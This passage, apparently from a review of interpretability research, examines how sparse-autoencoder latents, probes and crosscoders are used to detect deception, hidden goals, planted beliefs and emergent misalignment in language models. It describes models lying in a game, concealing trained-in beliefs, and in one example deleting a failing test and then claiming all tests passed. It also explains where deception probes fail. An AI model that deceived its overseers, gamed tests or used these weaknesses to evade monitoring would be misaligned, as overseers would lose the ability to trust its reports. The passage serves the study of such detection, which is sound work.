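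The novelty filter shows that a concept is uncommon in human play, as AlphaZero represents it. An idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use would also pass the filter.

In the final test, four top grandmasters tried to solve a set of positions, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's move more often on the new positions than on the first set, with gains of 6 to 42 percentage points.

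However, each round had only 12 or 16 positions, and the smallest gain was one extra position. If luck alone decided whether each player did better or worse, all four would improve one time in 16. The study also had no comparison group. The players may have learned the specific concepts, or they may have learned to look for the sort of move AlphaZero tends to play.

A larger study could separate these explanations by teaching half of the players one set of concepts and the other half a different set, then testing everyone on both. Players who had only picked up a general feel for AlphaZero's style would improve equally on both sets, while players who had learned the concepts should improve mainly on the set they studied. The study could also ask players to sort new positions by whether the concept is present, because someone can find AlphaZero's move for a reason unrelated to the concept.

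## Features labelled as deception or as goals

The label "deception" is much harder to check than "pets". A reader can see whether a passage mentions a pet, but a language model can write a false sentence without deceiving anyone. Deception depends on what the model treats as true and what it is trying to achieve, and the text may show neither. Labels for goals are hard to check for the same reason.

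### Kinds of deception

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Several other things look like it. The table gives a short prompt for each case and a feature that could respond to that prompt but not to the others.

| Case | Prompt | Answer | Feature that could respond only here |
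|---|---|---|---|
| Text about deception | "Summarise the story of the Trojan Horse." | An accurate summary | The topic of trickery |
| False statement | "Give me a wrong answer for a quiz: the capital of Australia." | "Sydney" | Contradictions of well-known facts |
| Role-played lie | "Play a pirate who lies about his treasure. Where is it?" | "I have no treasure." | The voice of a fictional character |
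| Misleading someone for an end | "Did all the original tests pass?" (The model has deleted one that failed, so that the user will accept its code.) | "Yes." | Hiding one's own earlier action |

A language model that saw only the top examples could easily label any of these features "deception" or "lying". Only the last case fits the strict definition, and even that feature might track only questions about tests.

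A misleading answer can also be a reflex. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators through its shape, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will then believe. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably acting more like the opossum than the poker player. Researchers can test this by changing what the listener believes and checking whether the behaviour changes. For example, a dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet when it only wants to play. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors.

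### Kinds of goal

A text can describe a goal, as when a captain in a novel wants to kill a whale. A prompt can assign one, such as "sell as many printers as you can". A goal can also steer a model's behaviour across settings without any instruction. Such a model might recommend the same brand of printer in travel advice, in an essay about offices and in a comment on someone's code.

A feature for the captain's ambition would probably respond to any story about ambition. A feature for the assigned goal might respond only to the instruction and stop activating once someone deleted it. Even the repeated mentions of the printer could come from a habit of adding a brand name to lists. If the model finds another way to promote the printer when it can't write lists, "goal" becomes a better description.

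Smith and colleagues explain why goals are hard to attribute. Beliefs and desires together predict actions, so an observer who knows two of the three can often work out the third. Observers can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety, but they are often unsure of both the beliefs and the desires of a language model, and many combinations fit the same action.

### The Secret Agenda

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested deception labels on lies that models told in a game. The game is adapted from Secret Hitler, in which a hidden leader tries to get elected. The model reads a scripted record of five rounds, learns that it is the Fascist Leader, and has to give a speech after two players demand to know its party. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them. All 38 models lied at least once.

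In Google's Gemma 2, SAE latents with automated labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one latent, labelled as secrecy in interactions, activated reliably.

They also steered Llama 3.3 70B with over 100 hand-picked latents, using a version of the game with snails and slugs instead of political parties. Fully turning down any single deception latent did not stop the slugs' leader from claiming to be a snail. The same tool could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so it worked for at least some concepts.

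The latents may have been inactive because they respond to text about lying rather than to lying itself. The dishonest speeches talk about transparency and shared values, so a latent for the topic of deceit would be unlikely to activate on them. The experiment is good evidence against interpreting these labels as "the model is lying", but weaker evidence that the labels are wrong about the topic.

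The steering result also has several possible explanations. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found that a label based on top examples can describe when a latent is active but miss what it causes. They also found that a model could do without any one of three latents, but not without all three. DeLeeuw and colleagues saw a hint of something similar when suppressing three latents together occasionally prevented the lie, although this also made the text much less coherent.

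One latent, labelled "People falling for deception or trickery", did make the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly when the latent was turned up to its maximum. To link that effect to the label, the researchers would also need to steer with random vectors of the same size, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did.

The samples were small and uneven, at 2 to 30 trials per model, and the researchers lost some records when a hosting service closed. "Lied at least once" is also an easy criterion to meet. Grok 3 lied in 2 of its 10 trials, and a model with a true lying rate of 20% per trial would lie at least once in ten trials 89% of the time. In the prompt, the researchers also ordered the model to play ruthlessly to win, so the lies are closer to role-play than to spontaneous deception. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge this and call their findings preliminary.

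#### The latents that seemed to work

The paper also reports a success. The researchers wrote 149 prompts in which a model playing a stock trader could trade on inside information. They sorted the answers into those that made the trade, those that found it but did not carry it out, and refusals. For each of about 65,000 latents, they then computed

|mean activation when trading − mean activation when refusing|

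and kept the latents with the largest differences. The top ones had labels such as "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". DeLeeuw and colleagues write that these fit the "expected domain knowledge" and suggest that the SAE captures patterns of ethical decision-making.

The paper lacks a shuffled-label baseline, which would repeat the whole search with "trade" and "refuse" assigned to the prompts at random. By the formula for the best chance correlation, searching this many latents with 149 examples should produce a correlation of about 0.39 by chance. That figure is only a guide, because ranking by raw difference also favours latents with large activations. After almost any search of this kind, a plot of the top-ranked latents will show two distinct patterns. The paper's other plots, which map the overall pattern of activations,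 don't depend on selecting top-ranked latents.

The real latents might well outperform the shuffled control, since an answer that places an order contains different words from a refusal. But that would only show that the latents respond to trading. A model that made the illegal trade and admitted it would be in the same group as one that hid it. To study deception, the researchers would have to compare trades the model disclosed with trades it concealed.

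The interpretation of the labels is also hard to refute, because nearly any latent related to finance would fit the expected domain knowledge, as would one labelled "secrecy" or "business ethics". The researchers could have tested the interpretation properly by writing down beforehand which labels would not fit.

### Probes trained on lies

A probe doesn't need an automated label, because it is trained on examples that someone has already sorted into lies and honest answers. But it can learn any other difference between the two groups.

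Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the best-known deception probe in 2025. They placed the same true facts after an instruction to be either honest or dishonest, and trained a linear probe to tell the two cases apart. They set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers and reported that it caught at least 96% of lies.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold using individual tokens pooled from all the ordinary answers, while the described method scores whole answers. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in a role-playing test, down from 96%. If one answer in 1,000 were a lie, only about 7% of the answers it flagged would be lies.

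#### Lies that come from training

Cooney and colleagues also built 13 models that had learned to hide something. One treats every user as a woman. It uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

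Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe scored 0.85 on lies that models were prompted to tell, but only 0.52 on these models. Its AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still tended to rank lies above honest answers, but the threshold set on ordinary chat no longer separated them. A probe that reads the activations while the model answers "did you lie?" scored 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored highest, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

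*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) found a similar gap in a detector that separated truthful answers from instructed lies almost perfectly but barely separated them from spontaneous ones.

#### Truth or obedience?

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, showed what some of these probes may be tracking. They asked a model for 7 + 6 and told it to put the answer in square brackets. They then compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. A truth probe should rank "(13)" higher. On tests of this kind, Goldowsky-Dill's main probe had an AUC of 0.17, and all but one of the other earlier probes also scored below 0.5. They seem to have learned to treat obedience as a sign of truth.

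The researchers also had models play characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. The same probe scored 0.862 when true answers came from the ordinary assistant and false ones from a character, but 0.438 when both kinds of answer followed the character's instructions. A new probe, trained partly on questions where following instructions required a false answer, scored 0.976 on this harder test.

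A user who asks a model to answer as a flat-earther is not necessarily misled by the answers. Von Klinski and colleagues deliberately count such answers as lies, because they contradict what the model says by default and can still do harm. "False by the assistant's own standards" is therefore a more accurate label for their new probe than "deception".

#### Better results

*Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies in English separated lies from honest answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUC of 1.000, and that a probe trained on one family of models worked on two others. These results are hard to explain as a quirk of one model or language. But an instruction to lie could also leave similar traces in every language, so transfer alone doesn't show which concept the probe detects.

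A detector with a very high AUC can still miss many cases when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification had an AUC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%. The probe also read the activations of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it replayed the actions of another, Gemini, so it could only detect what was in the transcript, not any private state of Gemini.

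Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the most impressive test so far in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts in which the text itself usually shows whether an answer is false. They then compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, one lying and the other telling the truth. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, yet a probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

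A feature for the topic of deception, or for a fictional character's voice, would be unlikely to do this. The two models might still have differed in ways unrelated to lying. In another test, the probes distinguished a model's true hidden goal from other goals with an AUC of up to 0.997, which a general difference between models can't explain. The probes might instead respond to how familiar the goal is from repeated exposure in training. A model that had the same training but admits its goal would be a useful control.

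The probes also did slightly better than language models that read only an agent's actions, with an AUC of 0.987 against 0.977 on a benchmark of hidden side tasks. The probes read the activations after a follow-up question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for. On a second benchmark, long episodes caused false alarms until the researchers asked specifically about a hidden side task. So the probes work best when someone already knows what kind of misbehaviour to ask about.

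### Why real examples are hard to obtain

Hollinsworth and colleagues say they detect statements the model believes to be false and do not try to detect an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues argue that a detector of strategic deception can't yet be tested properly because researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. They give several cases in which the obvious label may be wrong.

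In one scenario, the prompt makes the model a Secret Service agent who guards a secure facility and has a reason to hide a breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When the researchers asked who had likely written prompts like this, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

In another set of prompts, the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen when questioned, whereas telling it to stop role-playing almost always ended the personas in the first set. "I am Qwen" isn't a lie if the instruction changed what Gemini treats as true.

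In the third case, the user asks a question about viruses, claims that a correct answer will help to build a bioweapon, and demands a one-letter answer. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the plan, which a deceiver would be unlikely to do.

The usual ways around the problem help only partly. Looking for known falsehoods avoids the question of intent, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. Written reasoning can reveal a lie, but a detector tested only on such lies may miss those the model doesn't write down. Fine-tuning a model to lie may only teach it to say false things by reflex. Cooney and colleagues also point out that researchers can't prove a model is lying without some way to find out what it believes, so their test sets contain only lies that some method can already detect.

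This argument matters more when a probe doesn't fire than when it does. A probe that helps someone find an unauthorised action is useful even if "deception" is the wrong label for what it detected. But if a team takes the probe not firing as evidence of honesty, the label needs to be right.

### Plans in a Sokoban-playing network

Labels for plans are easier to test in a game, where the researcher can see everything the network does. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can get stuck permanently, so planning ahead helps. The network had learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game.

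Before training any probes, the researchers chose two concepts that a planner might use. For each square of the board, one concept is the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the other is the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either is labelled "never" if that move won't happen. The correct labels depend on what the network does later in the game, so no keyword or visible object reveals them.

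Linear probes on the network's activations predicted both concepts far better than probes on the board, so the network had already done much of the computation needed to predict them. The activation probes also became more accurate when the researchers made the player wait for five moves, which gave the network extra time to compute.

They then tested whether the network used these plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route:

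g′ = g + w

Here g is the list of activations at a square and w is the direction. They also added a direction pointing along the long route. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so with random directions of similar size.

| Layer | Player's route, probe | Player's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
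| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions were a necessary control because they redirected the player about 30% of the time. The gap is still large, especially in the last layer. Each column uses 200 levels, but these are 25 designs in eight orientations, so they provide less independent evidence than 200 different designs would.

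This is much better support than most deception labels have, and it justifies calling these features plans. It doesn't show that they represent the goal of getting boxes onto targets, because that goal stayed the same throughout while the route changed. Changing a feature for the goal itself should make the network seek a different outcome and find new routes to it on boards it hasn't seen.

### Evidence that would justify the label

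A researcher who wants to call a feature "deception" should first say which of the four cases the label covers, and fix the feature and its threshold before testing. For deception in the strict sense, the evidence would then need to include:

- *Matched answers.* The feature separates a lie from an honest answer in the same words, both between models and within one model.
- *Near misses.* It stays quiet on stories about fraud, honest mistakes, requested falsehoods and open role-play. Showing with 95% confidence that it responds to fewer than 1% of such cases takes about 300 of them without a single false alarm.
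- *Signs of belief and purpose.* The model acts on the truth elsewhere, and it changes or drops its story when the listener already knows the facts.
- *An intervention.* Weakening the feature makes lies rarer and leaves the text coherent, while random changes of the same size do not.

The intervention needs its own test because a feature can detect deception without controlling it, as *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found. A feature that passes every test except the intervention could still be called a sign of deception, but not a cause of it.

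A feature labelled as a goal should be active in varied settings where nobody mentions the goal, and it should predict which of two options the model will choose. Changing the feature should redirect those choices in settings that were not used to find it, including ones where the model cannot use its usual method. If the change affects only one task, the feature is better described as a plan or a habit.

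## Finding differences without a concept list

A deception probe only helps a team that thought to look for deception. If training has taught a model to promote one brand of printer, nobody will build a probe for that without first suspecting it. Several methods therefore start from a comparison instead of a concept. The researcher chooses two things to compare, such as two collections of text, a model before and after training, or cases where a model behaves in two different ways. An algorithm then ranks features by how much they differ between the two, and someone labels the top ones afterward.

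The features are unnamed during the search, so nobody can favour one for a promising label. But the contrast can still mislead, as it did in the search for reasoning features, where many of the top latents responded to stock phrases. Researchers who label the latents last still have to check for this.

### Known and unknown concepts

SAEs seem well suited to this kind of search, although they have done badly at other tasks. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are strong tools for discovering which concept matters, but weak for acting on one that someone has already named.

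Their argument starts with tasks where SAEs did not beat other methods. In one study of 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers trained on an SAE's latents did no better than classifiers trained on the model's own activations. In another, which started from a list of 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected the concepts better than an SAE did. Prompting and fine-tuning also beat SAEs at making a model talk about a given concept. In all of these tasks, the researchers supplied the concept.

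Peng and colleagues explain the detection results by pointing out that an SAE computes its latents from the activations, so the latents can't contain any extra information about the concept. This only rules out an advantage for the SAE when there is plenty of training data. With few examples, the latents might still help a classifier by presenting the same information in a form that is easier to use. The experiments are evidence against this, since the SAE didn't perform better on scarce or noisy data either.

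In some tasks, the concept is what researchers are trying to find. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined a model that had just written a line of verse ending in "grab it". They found active latents for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit", which the model then used to end the next line. The model had apparently planned its rhyme, and interventions supported this. An SAE is useful here because its list of candidates is short enough to search and specific enough to be informative; a latent for animals in general wouldn't have revealed the plan.

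Finally, Peng and colleagues argue that errors do less harm in discovery. A latent that misses half of the cases is a bad detector, but it can still lead a researcher to the right idea. The researcher can then check that idea by marking the concept in the data directly, without using the latent.

This last premise works best for claims about text that anyone can check, such as whether a headline asks a question. It works less well for a claim like "the model is hiding its goal", because no annotator can reliably mark where it is true. The evidence for the overall distinction is also fairly thin, with two main studies on each side. The same five people wrote both the position paper and one of the two studies that reported success. They acknowledge that SAEs have also had some good results on known concepts.

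The concepts are also "unknown" only in a limited sense. A researcher may know what surprise is but not that it predicts clicks. Because the method describes what it finds in ordinary language, it offers little help with AlphaZero's unnamed chess ideas.

### From headlines to hypotheses

The success by the same five people is a method for generating hypotheses. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, used it to ask what makes people click on a headline. Their data came from Upworthy, a website that had shown each visitor one of two headlines for the same article at random. The method has three steps:

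1. Train an SAE on text embeddings of the headlines.
2. Fit a regression that predicts which headline got more clicks, with a penalty strong enough to leave exactly 20 latents in use.
3. Show a language model headlines that activate each latent strongly or weakly, and have it write a label for the difference.

One of the labels was about being surprised or shocked. The labels are the hypotheses, so it matters how much predictive power is lost when a label replaces its latent. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts that have a property and texts that don't. Movva and colleagues prove that, for outcomes between 0 and 1,

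|S(label) − S(latent)| ≤ (1 − m) / r

where m is the smaller of selectivity and coverage, and r is the share of texts without the label or the share that leave the latent inactive, whichever is smaller. For rare concepts, r is close to 1. Suppose that headlines activating a latent win 20 percentage points more often than the others. If selectivity and coverage are both at least 90%, the label must make a difference of at least about 10 points. If either one falls to 80%, the guarantee is gone.

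Few labels are that accurate, as the audit of OpenAI's neuron labels showed. The researchers therefore also tested their own labels directly on 4,400 held-out examples. A language model marked which headlines fitted each label, without using the SAE. The researchers then estimated each label's effect in a regression that controlled for the other 19, and counted the effect as significant if p < 0.0025 (0.05 divided by 20). A correction for 20 tests is enough because the search over far more latents used only the training data.

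Fifteen of the 20 labels passed, compared with one, three and five for the three rival methods. Over three datasets, 45 of 60 labels passed, compared with 24 for the best rival. Some of the findings were also new. An earlier study of speeches in the US Congress had listed 300 phrases that distinguish the parties, and 28 of the 33 significant labels for those speeches still added information once the regression included the phrases. For example, the old list had "oil companies" as a Democratic phrase, which doesn't show the speaker's attitude, while the corresponding label was about criticising the companies.

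The effects on headlines were small. The surprise label alone predicted the winner with an AUC of 0.56, and all 20 labels together reached 0.69. The effects are also correlations, because Upworthy randomised which headline a visitor saw but its writers chose the wording. Headlines that mention surprise may therefore differ in other ways that the remaining labels don't capture. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes a version that accounts for other variables when selecting latents, although the researcher has to think of those variables first.

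The same approach can compare what two models write. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the share of responses asking the user for more context was 45.6 percentage points higher for Grok 4 than for GPT-5. A post on the same project, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, adds that Grok 4 states its assumptions more carefully than other leading models. Anyone can check such findings by counting the responses that show each behavior. But comparing outputs can't reveal a difference that hasn't yet affected the text, which is one reason to compare the models' activations.

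### One dictionary for two models

Comparing the internal features of related models is called model diffing. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this with a modified SAE. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used one to compare the base version of Gemma 2 2B with the version Google trained to chat. It works as follows:

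1. Run the same text through both models and record the activations at the same layer.
2. Combine the two sets of activations into one set of latent activations, fⱼ.
3. Give each latent two directions, aⱼ for the base model and cⱼ for the chat model, and rebuild each model's activations with its own directions:

base ≈ Σⱼ fⱼaⱼ + constant

chat ≈ Σⱼ fⱼcⱼ + constant

After training, the researcher compares the lengths of the two directions:

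½ (1 + (‖cⱼ‖ − ‖aⱼ‖) / max(‖cⱼ‖, ‖aⱼ‖))

A score near 0.5 means both models use the latent about equally. A score of 1 means the base direction has length zero, so the latent contributes nothing to the base model's reconstruction. Minder and colleagues count latents above 0.9 as "chat-only". In the original kind of crosscoder, the scores fall into three distinct groups (base-only, shared and chat-only), but the chat-only group does not necessarily show what training added.

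#### How the penalty creates false exclusives

The neat groups are largely a product of the sparsity penalty, which for each latent is

λ fⱼ (‖aⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖)

This penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive in two ways, one of which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. For example, a concept might have a strength of 0.2 in the base model and 1 in the chat model, with λ set to 0.5. As in the simplified SAE from Ma and colleagues, the penalty subtracts λ/2 from each strength, so the chat strength becomes 0.75 and the base strength, which is smaller than λ/2, becomes 0. The latent then scores as chat-only, although training merely made an existing concept five times stronger.

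The other is latent decoupling. Suppose both models represent refusals equally, with directions of length one. A single shared latent adds λf(1 + 1) to the penalty. A base-only latent and a separate chat-only latent, both active on every refusal, add the same amount, λf + λf. The penalty therefore does not favor the shared latent. Someone who looks only at the chat-only latent will think that refusals are new to the chat model. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind whose directions were identical.

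To detect such cases, they calculate how much of a chat-only latent best fits the base model's activations and divide that by the same quantity for the chat model. They do this separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction and for its error. In the shrinkage example, the error along the concept's direction is 0.2 for the base model and 0.25 for the chat model, so the error ratio is 0.8. This ratio should be near zero for a latent that is truly specific to the chat model. A high reconstruction ratio instead suggests decoupling, because other latents already supply the concept to the base model.

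Most of the original crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed at least one of these checks. The researchers then trained a crosscoder that drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of latents active on average (BatchTopK). Training no longer rewards shrinking a direction to zero, and a duplicated refusal latent takes up two of the active places instead of one. This version produced fewer chat-only latents, but most were genuine.

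#### Do the exclusive latents matter?

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents explain the chat model's behaviour. They added a group of latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's normal ones. For BatchTopK, the half of the latents with the highest exclusivity scores closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, while the lower half closed 6%. For the original crosscoder, the top half did about as well as the bottom half or worse, so its exclusivity score was not useful for finding the latents that explain the chat model's behaviour.

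Some of the surviving latents have clear labels. One activates at 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?", which fits a label about the model's own experiences much better than one about fear. Others respond to false claims by the user or to different reasons for refusing.

Even the corrected crosscoder misses a lot. Over full responses, adding the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than adding all its latents did. The crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that activates in new situations. If the base model represents refusal only when it reads about bureaucrats, and the chat model also does so when a user asks for a bomb recipe, the resulting latent may look new. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which extends the method to models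 with different designs, recommends it only as a first step and says researchers must follow it with other tests.

### Ten models with planted changes

Unlike chat training, which changes a great deal at once, teaching a model one false belief may change very little. A crosscoder can then fail to capture the change with little increase in total error, because its limited number of active latents reduces that error more by representing what the models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) modifies the crosscoder in three ways to address this.

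They reserve 80% of the dictionary for latents that aren't shared. They add a term to the training objective that requires these latents alone to predict the difference between the two models' activations:

‖(tuned − base) − Σⱼ fⱼ(tⱼ − aⱼ)‖²

where tⱼ is a latent's direction in the fine-tuned model, aⱼ is its direction in the base model, and the sum runs over the reserved latents. They also have both models answer ordinary prompts and run each answer through both models, because the new behaviour is more likely to show up in text that the fine-tuned model wrote.

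The researchers tried this on ten models with known changes. Two had learned false claims, including that professional bakers recommend baking cakes at 450°F. One gave hints about the word "gold" without revealing it. One had picked up a preference for cats from sequences of numbers. The other six had been trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice. For each model, they steered with the three reserved latents most specific to the fine-tuned version and read the text that activated those latents most.

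Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant latent in all ten models. A version that only reserves latents for shared concepts succeeded on six. The BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four with each of two settings, although another passage in the paper lists five successes for one of them. Steering with the cake latent made even the original model endorse the false baking advice. The evidence was weaker in other cases. Steering with the "gold" latents produced caution and riddles but never the word "gold", which appeared only in the top examples. Steering with the cat latent often produced general enthusiasm for animals.

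The researchers knew what they had planted when they judged these results. A separate test helps with this problem. A language model had to infer the purpose of the training from five top examples and two steered answers, with no hint about the subject. It did perfectly on the word game and less well on the liking for cats. Another concern is that the crosscoder's training data included, by default, the text used to fine-tune each model, which someone auditing a suspicious model might not have. The researchers report similar results without that text.

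#### What the null test rules out

A method designed to amplify small differences might also produce false ones, so Kassem and colleagues tested theirs on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. They measured each latent's exclusivity on a scale where 0.5 means equal directions. Every reserved latent fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and steering with any of them had no relevant effect.

This check on the training procedure is useful but easy to pass, because two identical models have identical activations on every text. Real fine-tuning always changes something, so a harder null baseline would compare a model with a copy trained on harmless text for just as long, and count how many of the top latents receive alarming labels.

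The paper's figures for false positives don't resolve this either. The "false positive" rates of 40% and 60% it reports for the rival methods are really miss rates, the shares of models in which those methods found nothing relevant. Of Delta-Crosscoder's own three candidates, the paper reports that usually only the top one affected the behaviour, so as many as two in three may have been false leads. False leads do little harm when there are only three candidates to check, provided someone checks them.

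### The persona features

OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment is the best-known case of a model comparison that found a feature nobody had listed. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it malicious in general. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, for example, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make quick money with suggestions such as robbing a bank. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) investigated what had changed inside the model.

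They used an SAE with 2.1 million latents and 44 prompts that tend to bring out the bad behaviour. They calculated how much each latent's average activation had risen after the training, averaged this over nine misaligned models, and kept 1,000 latents with large increases. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each one, adjusting the strength for the most promising so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. Ten latents stood out for making it misaligned. Turning these latents down in the misaligned models reduced the misbehaviour.

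The researchers interpreted the ten features only after this, by reading top examples themselves and having a language model label them. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts for a chatbot to play an uncensored persona. Several others involved sarcasm.

Steering was necessary because the size of a latent's increase was a poor guide to its effect. The toxic persona latent ranked tenth by increase, and none of the nine above it made the final list of ten, while another latent on that list ranked 573rd. If the researchers had read the ranking from the top and stopped at the first plausible name, they might have chosen a latent with little effect.

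Human expectations still entered in two places. The researchers had not listed the feature in advance, but they knew which misbehaviour they were looking for, and they needed prompts to elicit it and a grader to detect it. They also chose the word "persona", which suggests a character with consistent traits. Steering with this latent led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, so a broad label such as "bad answers" would be wrong. It is harder to say whether the latent represents a character or a style of speech.

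Wang and colleagues tried to remove part of this dependence by ranking latents on the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were all in the top 100, but someone would still have had to recognise them among the other 96. The researchers also say they don't know how to do the steering step for a misbehaviour nobody has foreseen. Monitoring a known latent looks more promising. The toxic persona latent became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the usual test still found no misaligned answers at that level.

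#### Choosing by name

A later study, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), changed the order of the steps. The researchers first compared harmful and harmless versions of four open models. Both versions had trained on the same subjects, so changes due to the subject alone should largely cancel out. For each subject, the researchers looked at the 200 latents that had risen most and the 200 that had fallen most. Most had no obvious link to misalignment and concerned things like the structure of a conversation. The researchers then read the labels and picked about 30 latents per model whose descriptions mentioned jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm, refusals and similar themes.

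Of the 126 latents they picked, 25 made a model misaligned. To see whether choosing by name had helped, they also steered three of the models, each with 50 random latents from the same top 200. The table gives the average, across latents, of the highest misalignment rate each one produced while the answers stayed coherent.

| Model | Chosen by label | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
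| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

So the labels were informative, even though four out of five of the chosen latents didn't work. The random sample suggests that the team missed few strong latents by ignoring those with dull labels. But choosing by label reintroduced a concept list. It worked because the researchers already knew what emergent misalignment looks like and what earlier studies had found. Someone looking for an unfamiliar problem wouldn't know which labels to pick.

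Steering can also exaggerate a feature's role. In Gemma 3 27B, steering one latent produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after the harmful training. In Qwen and Gemma 2, turning down the latent that was best at causing misalignment did not repair the misaligned models across subjects. A feature that can produce a behaviour isn't necessarily the one through which training produced it. Vetter and colleagues again found no correlation between how much a latent had changed and how well it steered.

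### Searching for what a model knows

A method that uses no labelled data can still return the wrong concept. The clearest example is contrast-consistent search (CCS). Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* as a way to find a model's latent knowledge even when its output contradicts that knowledge.

CCS starts with yes-or-no questions and writes each one in two versions, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One version is true and the other is false, but the researcher doesn't have to know which. The most obvious difference between them is the last word, so CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version and does the same for "No". It then trains a linear probe p, with outputs between 0 and 1, to minimise

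[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. Burns and colleagues argued that truth has this structure and that few other features in a model are likely to share it.

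Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. When the researchers put wrong answers into the prompt to mislead a model called UnifiedQA, the model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's accuracy stayed above 80%. The evaluation did use a little outside knowledge, because CCS doesn't identify which end of its scale means "true" and the researchers chose whichever gave the higher accuracy.

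#### The proof

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the structure isn't special to truth. A probe can score perfectly on the CCS objective by detecting any property of a question, such as whether it mentions a cat. If the question mentions a cat, the probe gives 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version, and if it doesn't, the probe reverses them. The two numbers always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so both terms of the objective are zero.

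They also proved that imperfect probes have the same problem. Wherever a probe gives an unwanted answer, replacing each of its two outputs, p, with 1 − p flips the answer. The score stays the same if the second term is slightly corrected to treat 0 and 1 alike. So for any CCS probe and any choice of answers, there is a probe with the same score that gives those answers.

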